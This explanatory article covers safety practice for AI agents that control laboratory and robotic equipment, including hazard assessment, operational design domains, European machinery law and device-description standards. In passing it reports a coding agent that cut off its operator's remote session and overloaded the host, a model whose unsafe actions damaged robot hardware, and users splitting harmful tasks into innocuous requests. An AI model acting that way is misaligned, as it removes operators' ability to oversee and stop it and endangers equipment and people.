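# Safety practice for AI agents that control laboratory, industrial and robotic equipment

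## How these agents work and why their physical errors cost more than software errors

An embodied agent is an AI model that plans and issues commands to physical equipment, either directly or through code that it writes. The equipment may be a robot arm, a chemical reactor, a microscope, a liquid handler (which pipettes measured volumes), or a programmable logic controller (a computer that runs factory machinery). Safety practice is what an operator does to limit the harm from a wrong command. It covers identifying hazards beforehand, telling the agent what the equipment can do and what supplies remain, checking plans, enforcing limits while the machines run, dealing with faults, and testing the whole system before giving the agent more freedom.

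One of the main settings for these agents is the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments, automated equipment performs them, and the results guide the next choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. King's group later built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened drug compounds in the closed loop that self-driving laboratories still follow. In 2023, Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4, planned palladium-catalysed reactions and carried them out on automated equipment. King is enthusiastic about such systems but lists among their dangers that they could automate error and tie scientific reasoning directly to hazardous physical actions.

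### From a request to a moving part

An example laboratory bench has a liquid handler, which dispenses liquid into plastic plates with 96 small wells; a robot arm, which carries plates and vials between stations; and a heated reactor, which is a stirred vessel with a heater and a thermometer. A chemist types a request to measure how the yield of a certain reaction changes between 40 and 80 °C. The request passes through several layers of software and electronics before a pump starts.

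The planning model, usually a large language model, first turns the request into steps: mix these reagents, carry the mixture to the reactor, hold 40 °C for half an hour, take a sample, repeat at 50 °C. It outputs either tool calls or a program. A tool call is a single structured command, such as "set the reactor to 60 °C", which the surrounding software executes at once, so the model receives the result before choosing the next command. A program contains many commands, along with the loops and conditions that govern them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write code for robots, laboratories and factories, notes that a program fixes in advance when to branch and what to repeat, while a series of tool calls leaves a transcript of past choices. Whoever approves the work can therefore read a program before anything moves, but the program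 may also keep running in a situation that nobody foresaw when the model wrote it.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its instructions, offers it a set of permitted functions, executes its output and keeps a record. Orchestration software coordinates the devices. On the bench, it keeps the arm out of the liquid handler while the pipetting head is moving and reserves the reactor for one experiment at a time. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes an orchestrator built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which AI models call outside tools. Every laboratory function is available through that protocol, so a person arranging blocks on a screen and an AI agent use the same interface.

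Below the orchestrator, each device has a driver, software that translates between a computer and that piece of hardware. The driver converts the orchestrator's command to heat to 60 °C into the sequence of bytes that this make of reactor requires. Most drivers are written by hand. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, a proposed protocol for connecting agents to instruments, cite the A-Lab at Berkeley, whose software controls 28 devices of 16 types, with a hand-coded adapter for each type. Language models now write this code too. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted ChatGPT for instrument-control scripts in MATLAB or Python, supplied details from the manufacturers' documentation, and refined the code over several rounds of feedback from the system. If a driver sends 60 to a reactor that uses degrees Fahrenheit,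 the error is easy to miss because the orchestrator's plan still looks correct.

The controller is the electronics or small computer in the device that runs the fast loop. It reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the target, adjusts the heater current and repeats. A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow for that loop, so it sets targets and leaves the controller to reach them. The actuator, at the end of the chain, is the heater, pump or motor that changes something in the world. The bench's reactor also has an interlock, a device that prevents an action unless a safety condition holds, whatever the agent commands. This one is a switch that cuts the heater circuit above a fixed temperature.

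Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions, with no written step in between for anyone to inspect. An agent can also call such a network as one of several skills. People can then read the program that calls the network, but not how the network produces the motion.

Laboratory systems differ in what sits between the model and the instrument. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a reactor for atomic layer deposition, a process that grows thin films one atomic layer at a time. The model's output passes through a harness and a Python interface, then over a network connection to a program in LabVIEW (a common laboratory control language), and then to the reactor. The same paper describes an atomic force microscope agent with a tool that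 runs model-written Python directly. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chromatography laboratory with more checks, where an agent interprets results and proposes the next measurement. The agent can request anything, but it cannot bypass the separate services that validate each proposal or the service beside the instrument's computer that keeps a queue and a list of approved methods.

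For this reason it makes little sense to ask whether a model alone is safe to run a reactor. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines the system to be judged as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment with its consequences, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing the harness can change what happens even if the model stays the same. In the evidence the paper reviews, agents' means of acting have grown more convincingly than the proof that they complete work robustly, recover from errors or stay within their authority.

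Agents are still gaining new ways to control equipment. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of a shared specification through which agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) reports that integrating a laboratory's hardware takes weeks or months without the standard and hours or minutes with it, though this is the developer's own figure. If it holds up, the standard saves time but also removes an accidental safeguard, because a specialist learns how each device goes wrong during those weeks of integration.

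### Physical tests and software tests

The agents that now write robot and laboratory code grew out of software engineering, where it works well for an agent to edit the program, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. Li and colleagues argue that this loop depends on conditions programmers take for granted: the tests usually come with the code, they cost almost nothing to run, and a small isolated test tends to give the same answer each time. Equipment comes with no such tests, so somebody has to define success, build a way of observing it, and pay for every trial. They conclude that for agents acting on the physical world, trustworthy evidence about what a program does is increasingly scarce, while the program gets cheaper to write.

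The plainest difference is that physical errors use up materials. A failed software test leaves the source code unchanged, but a failed bench run has used pipette tips, a plate, reagents and perhaps part of an irreplaceable sample. Zhu and colleagues design their protocol for instrument operations that consume materials, take minutes to hours, need exclusive access to the machine, and can injure people or destroy equipment. Their specification has not been tested in trials, but these properties do not depend on whether the protocol works.

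Physical errors are also harder to undo. Version control can restore yesterday's version of a program in a second, but it can't recover a spilled vial. Li and colleagues report a simulation benchmark, Embodied First Exam, that shows how much an agent can benefit from being able to undo its mistakes. In it, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works on 391 core tasks with simulated robots. With only the robot's sensors and no resets, it succeeds on 28% of the tests. When it may reset without limit and return to saved states, it succeeds on 53%. In two thirds of those successes, the final attempt began from a saved state, so the agent had retried the hard stage without repeating the earlier ones. Real hardware has no saved states. A laboratory can engineer a reset, such as a wash cycle or a routine that puts objects back, but the quality of that routine can affect the experiment's results.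 A reset that always restores a tidy bench keeps trials running, but it also hides the untidy conditions in which the program most needs testing.

A half-finished action is in some respects worse than a failed one. Suppose a liquid handler stalls after filling 40 of 96 wells. Running the program again from the top would dose those 40 wells twice. Resuming at well 41 is right only if that well is empty, and even then the first wells will have reacted for ten minutes longer than the last ones. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey about gels, polymers and similar materials, describes the problem formally. At each cycle *t*, the agent has a history *h*ₜ of past actions and observations. It picks an action *a*ₜ with cost *c*(*a*ₜ) from a feasible set *A*(*h*ₜ), which depends on that history, and receives an observation *o*ₜ. A well-isolated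 software test wipes the history before each run, so the agent always chooses from the same options. On the bench, every action, including every mistake, changes the options for the next one.

The observation *o*ₜ is also less complete than it looks. A programmer can print any variable, but the bench's reactor has only one thermometer, and the liquid near the wall may be hotter than the liquid around the probe. The robot arm's camera shows whether a vial has a cap but not whether the cap is tight. Embodied First Exam also tested the effect of fuller information. Letting the agent query the exact state of every object raised its success from 28% to 45%. The query and resets together gave 68%, compared with 77% for full access to the simulator. The query helped little on stages that need precision, where it turned 21% of 91 earlier failures into successes, compared with 19% for a plain rerun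 with the success signal hidden and 36% for resets. These results come from one model on simulated robots. They measure how much an agent gains from aids that are unavailable on hardware, and do not predict its success rate on a real bench.

Identical runs can also end differently because friction, contact and sensor noise vary from trial to trial. Chen and colleagues add that instruments drift, reagents age and differ between lots, and the same nominal recipe can give a different material depending on mixing order, timing and room conditions. One good run therefore does not show that a procedure is reliable. Repeating a deterministic simulation with the same settings adds no evidence, because it gives the same result each time.

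All of this makes testing slower and more expensive, as two figures in the review by Li and colleagues illustrate. In Eurekaverse, a language model writes practice terrains for a four-legged robot, and the only way to judge a set of terrains is to train robots on them. A full search takes five rounds with eight training runs in each. The language model's fees come to about 15 dollars, and the training occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours. At an illustrative rental price of one dollar per processor-hour, judging the programs would cost 192 dollars, nearly thirteen times as much as writing them, and that excludes any testing on a real robot. In a separate study, an automated robot station completed about 850 physical trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. That is very fast for physical testing, but it is still only about one trial every 100 seconds on a station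 dedicated to running them. Because the two figures come from different studies and measure different things, they support the general argument better than any particular ratio.

Some experiments allow no rehearsal. SlowLab, another study in the same review, gives an agent a single one-year growing season in four simulated greenhouse compartments, after which it must recommend a climate policy. Three low-cost language-model agents ended up near a standard grower's setting and below a conventional statistical optimiser that had started from that setting. They ran the compartments as two fixed batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. Waiting until a run ends to look at the results does little harm when runs are easy to repeat, but these agents had only one season.

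### What a mistake can cost

"Cost" covers several kinds of loss, which differ mainly in what it takes to remedy them. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Loss | How it could happen on the bench | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | The liquid handler fills a plate with the wrong buffer | A new plate, tips and reagent |
| Irreplaceable samples | The arm drops the only vial of a patient's tissue extract | No recovery |
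| Equipment | The arm swings into the pipetting head | Repair, recalibration and a wait for parts |
| Machine time | The reactor holds 60 °C overnight with nothing in it | The hours are gone, and every later experiment moves back |
| False data | A loose lid lets solvent evaporate, and the log shows a normal run | Someone has to notice, then repeat whatever relied on the result |
| Injury | The arm moves while a technician is reaching for a plate | Medical care, and possibly no full recovery |

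Li and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a frontier model directly controlled a robot's gripper. The evaluators stopped testing on the real robot after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

False data deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the one loss that can look like success. Unlike a broken pipette tip, which stops the work, a wrong yield goes into the database, and in a self-driving laboratory it also affects which experiments run next. After a falsely low yield at 60 °C, for example, the software avoids that region and uses the following week's reagents elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues insist that a number without a unit, a calibration and an uncertainty is not a measurement. For an agent that acts on its own readings, this is as much about safety as about good record-keeping. The software or model that judges whether a run succeeded can also be wrong, which is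 a second way for bad results to enter the record.

Preventing one loss can also cause another. Stopping the reactor at the first odd reading protects the equipment but may ruin the sample inside. An operator who has ranked the losses for that experiment can decide whether to stop, but one whose only rule is "avoid failures" cannot.

### Where the contrast weakens

Many software errors are irreversible. Version control cannot restore a live database or an outside service, just as it cannot restore a robot's surroundings, and Zhu and Cai point out that one short API call may affect a working bank or hospital. Agents on robotics projects have also done purely digital damage. In a preliminary run of one system that Li and colleagues review, the coding agent cut off the operator's remote session and overloaded the host computer with processes.

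Physical errors can do very little harm. In one testbed from the same review, a laboratory robot mixes dye solutions until their absorbance matches a target spectrum. It ran six campaigns of 48 iterations each without manual intervention, and a bad mixture wastes a little dye and a few minutes. Teams that want to learn how an agent behaves around real pumps and sensors have good reason to start with a testbed like this.

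It is therefore useful to classify individual actions by what they use up, whether they can be reversed, and who or what is nearby. A robot arm moving an empty plate across a lab bench poses about as little risk as a software test, but using the same arm to carry a vial of hot solvent is more dangerous, even though the two commands may differ by a single argument.

### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

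Small error rates compound over a procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing one plate on the bench takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps fail independently, and any failure ruins the plate. The chance that the whole run succeeds is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so nearly one run in five fails.

If a plate with its reagents costs 200 dollars and has a 0.82 probability of success, the expected number of ruined plates for each good one is (1 − 0.82) / 0.82, or about 0.22. That wastes about 45 dollars per good plate, on top of the 200 dollars for the good plate itself. This amount depends strongly on the length of the procedure and the reliability of each step.

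| Steps | Reliability of each step | Whole run succeeds | Waste per successful plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 98% | 4 dollars |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 45 dollars |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 358 dollars |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 131 dollars |

Lost machine time can be estimated the same way, but it also depends on when a failure is noticed. If each step takes six minutes, a full run takes two hours. When nobody notices a failure until the end, failed runs use about 27 minutes of machine time per good plate. If the system instead stops at the step that failed, which on average comes about halfway through, they use about 14 minutes. Under these assumptions, early detection halves the lost time but saves no plates. On a real bench it might save plates too, since a fault at step 3 may come before the expensive reagent goes in.

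The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. This holds reasonably well for a tip that occasionally fails to seat, but not at all for a systematic error. A wrong plate height in the liquid handler's settings, for example, will ruin the second plate exactly as it ruined the first. An agent that keeps retrying, as it would in software, then turns one 200-dollar loss into five. Persistent retries can also be hazardous near people, a warning Li and colleagues repeat from a study of an unmodified coding agent on robot tasks.

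For a unique sample, the 82% is the chance that it survives, and the 45-dollar figure doesn't apply because there are no other plates to average over. To have a 99% chance of getting the sample through the same 20 steps, an operator needs each step to work about 99.95% of the time, or to fail roughly once in 2,000 attempts.

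## Assessing the hazards and setting the limits of use

Before connecting an agent to anything that moves or heats, an operator carries out a hazard assessment to work out what will happen when a step goes wrong, because a failure rate shows only how often it will. Machine safety already has an established procedure for this. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a manufacturer to define the limits of the machine's use, identify its hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of harm, decide whether the risk needs reducing, and then remove or reduce it. The regulation counts as a hazard only what could injure people or damage their health, so an operator who also wants to prevent lost samples and broken pumps has to assess those risks separately.

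### Commands that are wrong, late, repeated or missing

The assessment starts with a list of the equipment, the materials and the people nearby. For each machine, the list should record everything it can do, since an agent may send any command that the driver accepts. If a heater can reach 150 °C, the list should give 150 °C, even if nobody plans to exceed 80 °C. Materials include cleaning fluids, waste and batteries. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chemist Eye* that a fire close to a mobile robot could be more severe because the robot's lithium battery is flammable. People include the technician who refills the pipette tips and the night cleaner who doesn't know that the robot arm can start by itself.

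The operator then works out what happens if each command the agent can send is wrong, late, repeated or missing. Three commands from the illustrative bench show how much the consequences differ.

| Command | Wrong | Late | Repeated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 ml of reagent to the reactor | A different reagent goes in and reacts violently | A reagent meant for a cold mixture enters a hot one | A double dose gives off more heat than the reactor can shed | The reactor heats an incomplete mixture and the log records a false yield |
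| Move the arm to the reactor | The arm hits the pipetting head | The arm arrives after a technician has reached in | The arm pushes a second vial into an occupied holder | The next step samples a vial that is not there |
| Stop heating | Another device stops and the heater stays on | The mixture overheats for as long as the delay lasts | Nothing further happens | Heating continues until something else cuts the power |

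One use of the table is to decide what the software should do when a device fails to confirm a command. Sending "stop heating" again is harmless and probably wise, but sending "add 5 ml" again may double the dose. A general rule to retry after a timeout would therefore be dangerous for some commands. An agent that keeps retrying makes the double dose more likely, and *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists such dead loops among the faults in agents' planning.

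The "missing" column also covers loss of the agent. A bench controlled by a model in a distant data centre will eventually lose its connection. The European Union's regulation requires machines to be designed so that losing or regaining power or the network connection does not create a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding.

Checking commands one at a time misses hazards that arise from combinations. Suppose the liquid handler rinses its lines with bleach, the reactor drains acid, and both outlets lead to one waste bottle. Each command is correct on its own, but the mixture releases chlorine gas. The LessWrong post *Safe(r) self-driving labs* notes that components which appear safe in separate evaluations can be unsafe together, and that a compound harmless in small quantities may become hazardous at larger scale. The operator therefore also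 needs to check every pair of commands that share a vessel, a space or a supply.

### Rating the risk and choosing a safeguard

Many assessments score severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiply the scores. This is quick but can mislead. If a permanent injury scores 4 for severity and a wasted plate scores 1, an injury once in ten years and a wasted plate every month may both end up with a score of 4. Sorting hazards by severity first, then using likelihood to set priorities within each level, is safer. Assessments can also consider whether the harm is reversible, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. The Machinery Regulation uses these criteria to classify whole categories of machine, but they also suit a single bench. For example, a technician has less chance of avoiding a robotic arm whose next move depends on a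 model's latest decision than one that repeats the same path all day.

Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. A pump's failure history helps predict how it will perform next month, but an agent's history may stop being relevant when the supplier updates the model or a chemist words a request differently. The operator can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent will eventually send the dangerous command, then estimating how often a separate safeguard would fail to prevent the harm.

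Suppose the agent sends 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 would overheat the reactor. That is one dangerous command every 50 days on average. With a thermal cut-out that fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the agent, the reactor would overheat once in 50,000 days, or about 137 years. Halving the agent's error rate without adding a cut-out would only lengthen the interval from 50 days to 100.

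The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A second language model that reviews the first one's commands may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so multiplying their error rates would overstate the protection. A cut-out is not independent of the agent if the agent can change its threshold. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings if doing so could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

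The regulation also requires designers, in order of preference, to eliminate the hazard or minimise the risk through the design itself, add protective measures against the remaining risk, and inform users about any risk that is left. For a laboratory heater, the first step might be to make it too weak to pass the dangerous temperature, the second to add a cut-out, and the third to attach a warning label. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to exceed 80 °C is closest to the warning label. It may well reduce the number of bad commands, but it does not stop the equipment from carrying out those the agent still sends.

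This caution is needed because of what *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the syntax-to-safety gap. A language model can write a command that is syntactically valid but physically dangerous, because valid syntax does not show whether the command will cause overheating, toxic exposure or a collision. A trained chemist may notice the first signs of a runaway reaction and intervene, but when no chemist is present, that protection has to be built into the equipment.

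### Writing the limits as an operational design domain

The assessment should produce a written operational design domain: the stated conditions within which the system is designed to operate. The term comes from vehicle automation, where a domain might cover dry motorways in daylight. *Safe-SDL* applies it to laboratories and gives it a mathematical form. Let *x* be the state of the laboratory, a list of numbers covering temperatures, pressures, positions, the amounts and locations of materials, room conditions and progress through the procedure. The domain is then the set

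C = { *x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *m* }

where each function *c*ᵢ expresses one of the *m* limits. A value of zero or below means that the laboratory is within that limit, and a positive value means that it has crossed it. The limits can concern equipment, chemical compatibility, zones closed to a robot or the order of steps. For the illustrative bench, six of them might be as follows.

| Limit | Constraint function | Safeguard that works whatever the agent commands |
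|---|---|---|
| The liquid in the reactor stays at or below 80 °C | Temperature in °C minus 80 | A thermostat with its own probe cuts the heater |
| The reactor holds at most 200 ml | Volume in ml minus 200 | A level switch stops the pump |
| Bleach and acid never share a vessel | Number of vessels that contain both | Separate waste bottles with connectors that cannot be swapped |
| The arm stays 5 cm clear of the pipetting head | 5 minus the distance in cm | Closed zones in the robot's own safety controller |
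| The arm is still while the guard door is open | Arm speed if the door is open, otherwise 0 | A door switch stops the arm |
| The heater runs only after the stirrer has started | Heater power if the stirrer is off, otherwise 0 | A relay feeds the heater only while the stirrer turns |

The highest temperature the agent may request must be lower than the highest temperature the liquid may reach. If the liquid's limit is 80 °C, the thermometer can be wrong by 2 °C and the controller overshoots its target by up to 3 °C, the agent may request at most 75 °C. The chemist's original request for yields between 40 and 80 °C therefore cannot run as written. Either the series stops at 75 °C or a person reopens the assessment to see whether the reactor can safely go higher. The agent may propose a higher limit but should not be able to set it.

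Equipment can be within its limits now and still be on course to exceed them. A reactor at 79 °C satisfies the first constraint even if the reaction is producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a safety envelope, the set of states from which the system can still be kept within its limits. It keeps the equipment inside this envelope with control barrier functions, which alter commands just enough to stay within those limits.

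*Safe-SDL* describes the domain as the region where the AI's actions are guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee holds only if the list of constraints is complete and the sensors that supply *x* are accurate. For example, a list of forbidden chemical pairs permits any dangerous pair that nobody thought of. A list of approved mixtures blocks those pairs, but it also blocks new experiments until someone reviews them. A bench that repeats known assays loses little by using an approved list. In a laboratory meant to make unfamiliar compounds, an approved list removes much of the benefit of autonomy, and limiting each trial to a very small volume may be the better compromise.

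The domain should also state who may be present, what ventilation must be running, and which versions of the model and drivers the operator assessed. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for documented limits and a formal safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) whenever a robot runs unattended or shares its space with people.

### Classes of risk, and why misuse is a separate problem

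Published classifications can help identify hazards the assessment may have missed. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) covers accidents from near misses to catastrophic failures and compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies such as cars. Tang and colleagues classify each risk by the user's intent (malicious or not), the scientific domain (chemical, biological, radiological, physical, informational or an emerging technology) and what is harmed (human health, the natural environment or the socioeconomic environment). The chlorine in the waste bottle would be an unintended chemical risk to human health.

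These classes describe the kind of harm but do not rank it, so they cannot replace the severity ratings. They also fit some losses badly, such as an irreplaceable tissue extract, which has no obvious place among the three kinds of impact. For a small bench, they are mainly useful for prompting questions about domains that its operators know less well. A chemist who adds a biological assay, for instance, may assume that small volumes keep accidents small. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, says this is true of most chemical incidents but not of organisms, which can multiply after a release.

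The same review separates safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. The two need different defences. The 80 °C cut-out works equally well for honest and dishonest users, but it cannot stop someone from making a poison at 60 °C with every constraint satisfied. Tang and colleagues describe a user who divides a harmful task into innocuous parts, so that no single request looks suspicious. Preventing such misuse requires checking who is asking, what they are making and how their requests fit together. Those checks would not have prevented the chlorine, which came from a legitimate experiment. The likelihood of an attack must also be estimated differently from that of an accident, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard.

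### Accidents on record

The likelihood of an accident would be easier to estimate if laboratories pooled their accident records. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* reports that there is no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses. It cites partial statistics that count more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001, most of them with casualties. These figures cover laboratories in general, with no separate rate for equipment under AI control.

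In one documented case, organisers halted a robot evaluation after a frontier model's unsafe actions damaged hardware. This case does not show how often such damage occurs or how often people get hurt. Tang and colleagues illustrate their classes mostly with hypothetical mistakes, such as wrong reaction parameters that set off an explosion. Until a register records both accidents and hours of operation, a shortage of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety.

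Accidents that did not involve AI can still inform safety practice. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* examines one such accident, an explosion at a university. The day before, ungrounded metal equipment had given off static sparks several times, and a pressure vessel had made a cracking sound when someone pressed the button on its digital gauge, but nobody investigated. Inspectors had audited 118 chemical laboratories before the accident, but in many cases the lead researcher had not corrected the faults they found. The safety plan also lacked comprehensive guidance on assessing risks. The paper recommends that when a near miss reveals a high-risk situation, all work should stop until an investigation is complete.

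An agent-controlled bench would miss the cracking sound unless someone had fitted a microphone and set up the software to detect it, but it can log every command that a safeguard blocked. If the thermal cut-out has tripped three times in a month, the operator has a record of three near misses and a reason to revise the estimate of one dangerous command every 50 days.

### What European law requires

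The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Its main duties fall on manufacturers. The European Union treats several machines as one machine if they work towards the same end under joint control, and it treats anyone who builds machinery for their own use as a manufacturer. A laboratory that links a liquid handler, an arm and a reactor through one orchestrator may therefore count as a manufacturer, even if it bought all the equipment.

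The regulation exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig built for one project could qualify. An off-the-shelf robot arm bolted to a permanent bench is less likely to qualify, since it was neither specially designed for research nor installed for temporary use. Where the exemption applies, the employer still has duties under national workplace-safety law.

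Several of the regulation's requirements are directly relevant to agents. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and operates with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year. The regulation also requires an emergency stop on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards.

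Whether an AI system faces the strictest legal requirements depends on what it does. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A network that monitors a camera and stops a robot arm when someone approaches performs a safety function, but a language model that chooses the next reaction temperature does not, provided a separate cut-out protects people if it chooses badly. Keeping the agent out of the safety functions therefore simplifies both the legal position and the engineering. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned from data but no longer changes in use.

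TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory and lab hardware* suggests that a file describing equipment to an agent under Anthropic's new hardware standard may itself be a regulated safety component if it limits an arm's speed and angles. This is a journalist's reading, and it probably goes too far for a file that only informs the agent. The argument is stronger if the robot's controller enforces the limits in the file, because the definition of a safety component includes software. But the component must also be placed on the market independently, and the category for self-evolving machine learning would not cover a fixed list of limits.

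In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the first annex to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. As a result, only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that classifies it as high-risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

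Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly performs safety-critical functions and its failure can kill. The timetable alone does not show that protection will be weaker, since the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028. Whether workers lose protection depends on what the Commission writes and whether it finishes on time. An operator who installs a machine-learning safety component in 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements before the more detailed ones are available.

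### The revised standard for industrial robots

Laws state what a machine must achieve, and technical standards give more detailed ways of achieving it. For industrial robots the main standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the application built around it. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that both parts became harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The new regulation replaces that directive less than five months later.

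The revision largely replaces the single reliability requirement for all safety-related controls with a default performance level for each safety function. Performance levels grade reliability from a, the lowest, to e. In Part 2, the emergency stop has a default of c. The protective stop, which guards and sensors trigger automatically, has a default of d, as does the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. A new Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and usually requires only level b.

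Part 2 now also contains the rules for robots that work beside people, including limits on contact force and pressure and requirements for monitoring the distance between person and robot. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists cybersecurity, where it affects robot safety, among the additions to Part 1. If an arm takes commands from a networked agent, someone who gains access to the network may be able to move it.

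A robot arm can comply with its safety standard without making the whole bench compliant. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine and is written for industrial environments. It excludes hazards from use in potentially explosive surroundings and from uses with hygienic requirements. An operator whose arm carries open vials of flammable solvent or plates of living cells has to assess those hazards by other means.

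## Telling the agent what the equipment and the agent itself can do

An agent needs an accurate account of the equipment before it plans anything. The limits in a hazard assessment stop dangerous commands, but an agent that doesn't know those limits will keep planning experiments that cannot finish. If it plans a series of runs up to 80 °C on a bench that rejects any command above 75 °C, the last run fails after the liquid handler has dispensed the reagents.

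Capability awareness, a working term, means the agent's correct knowledge of what it and the equipment can and cannot do. The term covers several ideas that researchers usually treat separately. Feasibility is whether an action can succeed from the equipment's current state. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make available to a particular machine. For example, lifting a small vial is an affordance for an arm with a narrow gripper but not for one with a wide suction cup. Capability matching compares what a task needs with what the available devices and skills can do.

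### Device, skill and permission

Before sending a command, an agent needs to know whether the device can carry it out, whether the agent can do the task reliably with that device, and whether the operator allows it. The manufacturer can supply a heater's temperature range, but only trials show how often a robotic arm puts a cap on straight, and permission has to come from whoever is responsible for the lab bench. The entries below are illustrative.

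| Request | Can the device do it? | Can the agent do it reliably? | Does the operator allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the liquid to 78 °C | Yes, the heater reaches 150 °C | Yes, one command sets the target | No, the highest request allowed is 75 °C |
| Tighten the cap on a vial | Yes, the gripper is strong enough | It succeeded in 46 of 50 trials | Yes, unless the sample is irreplaceable |
| Measure the liquid's acidity | No, the bench has no pH probe | No | The operator has set no rule |

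In LAP, an untested protocol for connecting agents to instruments, Zhu and colleagues give each capability in the device description a safety class that determines what permission it needs. S0 covers emergency stops, which are always available, and S1 covers routine, reversible work. S2 covers actions that are costly or hard to reverse, or that use up an irreplaceable sample. These need an operator's confirmation or a standing policy. S3 covers hazards such as lasers, high voltage or robots moving near people, and needs approval from a designated safety authority. Because the class belongs to the capability, "heat the reactor" would have the same class for water as for a flammable solvent. An operator would have to classify it by the most hazardous material the reactor may hold, or split it into separate capabilities.

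Permission to use a device also differs from permission to change the experiment. The blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes three kinds of authority: judging whether a measurement is good enough, using up a fresh plate, and changing an experimental setting. A laboratory may want to grant one of these without the others.

### How the Model Hardware Standard describes a device

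The Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's August 2026 specification, is largely a way of telling an agent what a device can do. It works with any device that has a programming interface, and Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic's model, Claude, and other companies' models can use it.

The process starts with a driver for each device, built to a common pattern with simple commands to read or write a value. On the illustrative bench, the agent would read the reactor's temperature or write a new target for it in the same way as it would for the arm's position. The driver also makes the device discoverable on the network in a standard format, so the agent can find it without a custom translation program.

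The operator should decide which commands need approval by their physical effect, not by whether they are labelled "read" or "write". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that a "read" command is not automatically harmless. Checking a temperature that the reactor already reports changes nothing, but taking a new optical reading may expose a light-sensitive sample to light.

Next, users record what the code doesn't show by writing notes in ordinary language in the driver's fields called tags. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robot arm, which the agent needs to know to move the arm safely. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about their equipment. A tag for the bench's reactor might read "the liquid near the wall runs hotter than the probe shows", which an experienced technician would know.

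The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic overstates when it claims that this file gives the agent everything it needs to operate the device, since it concedes in the same announcement that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. In a trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, staff had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors.

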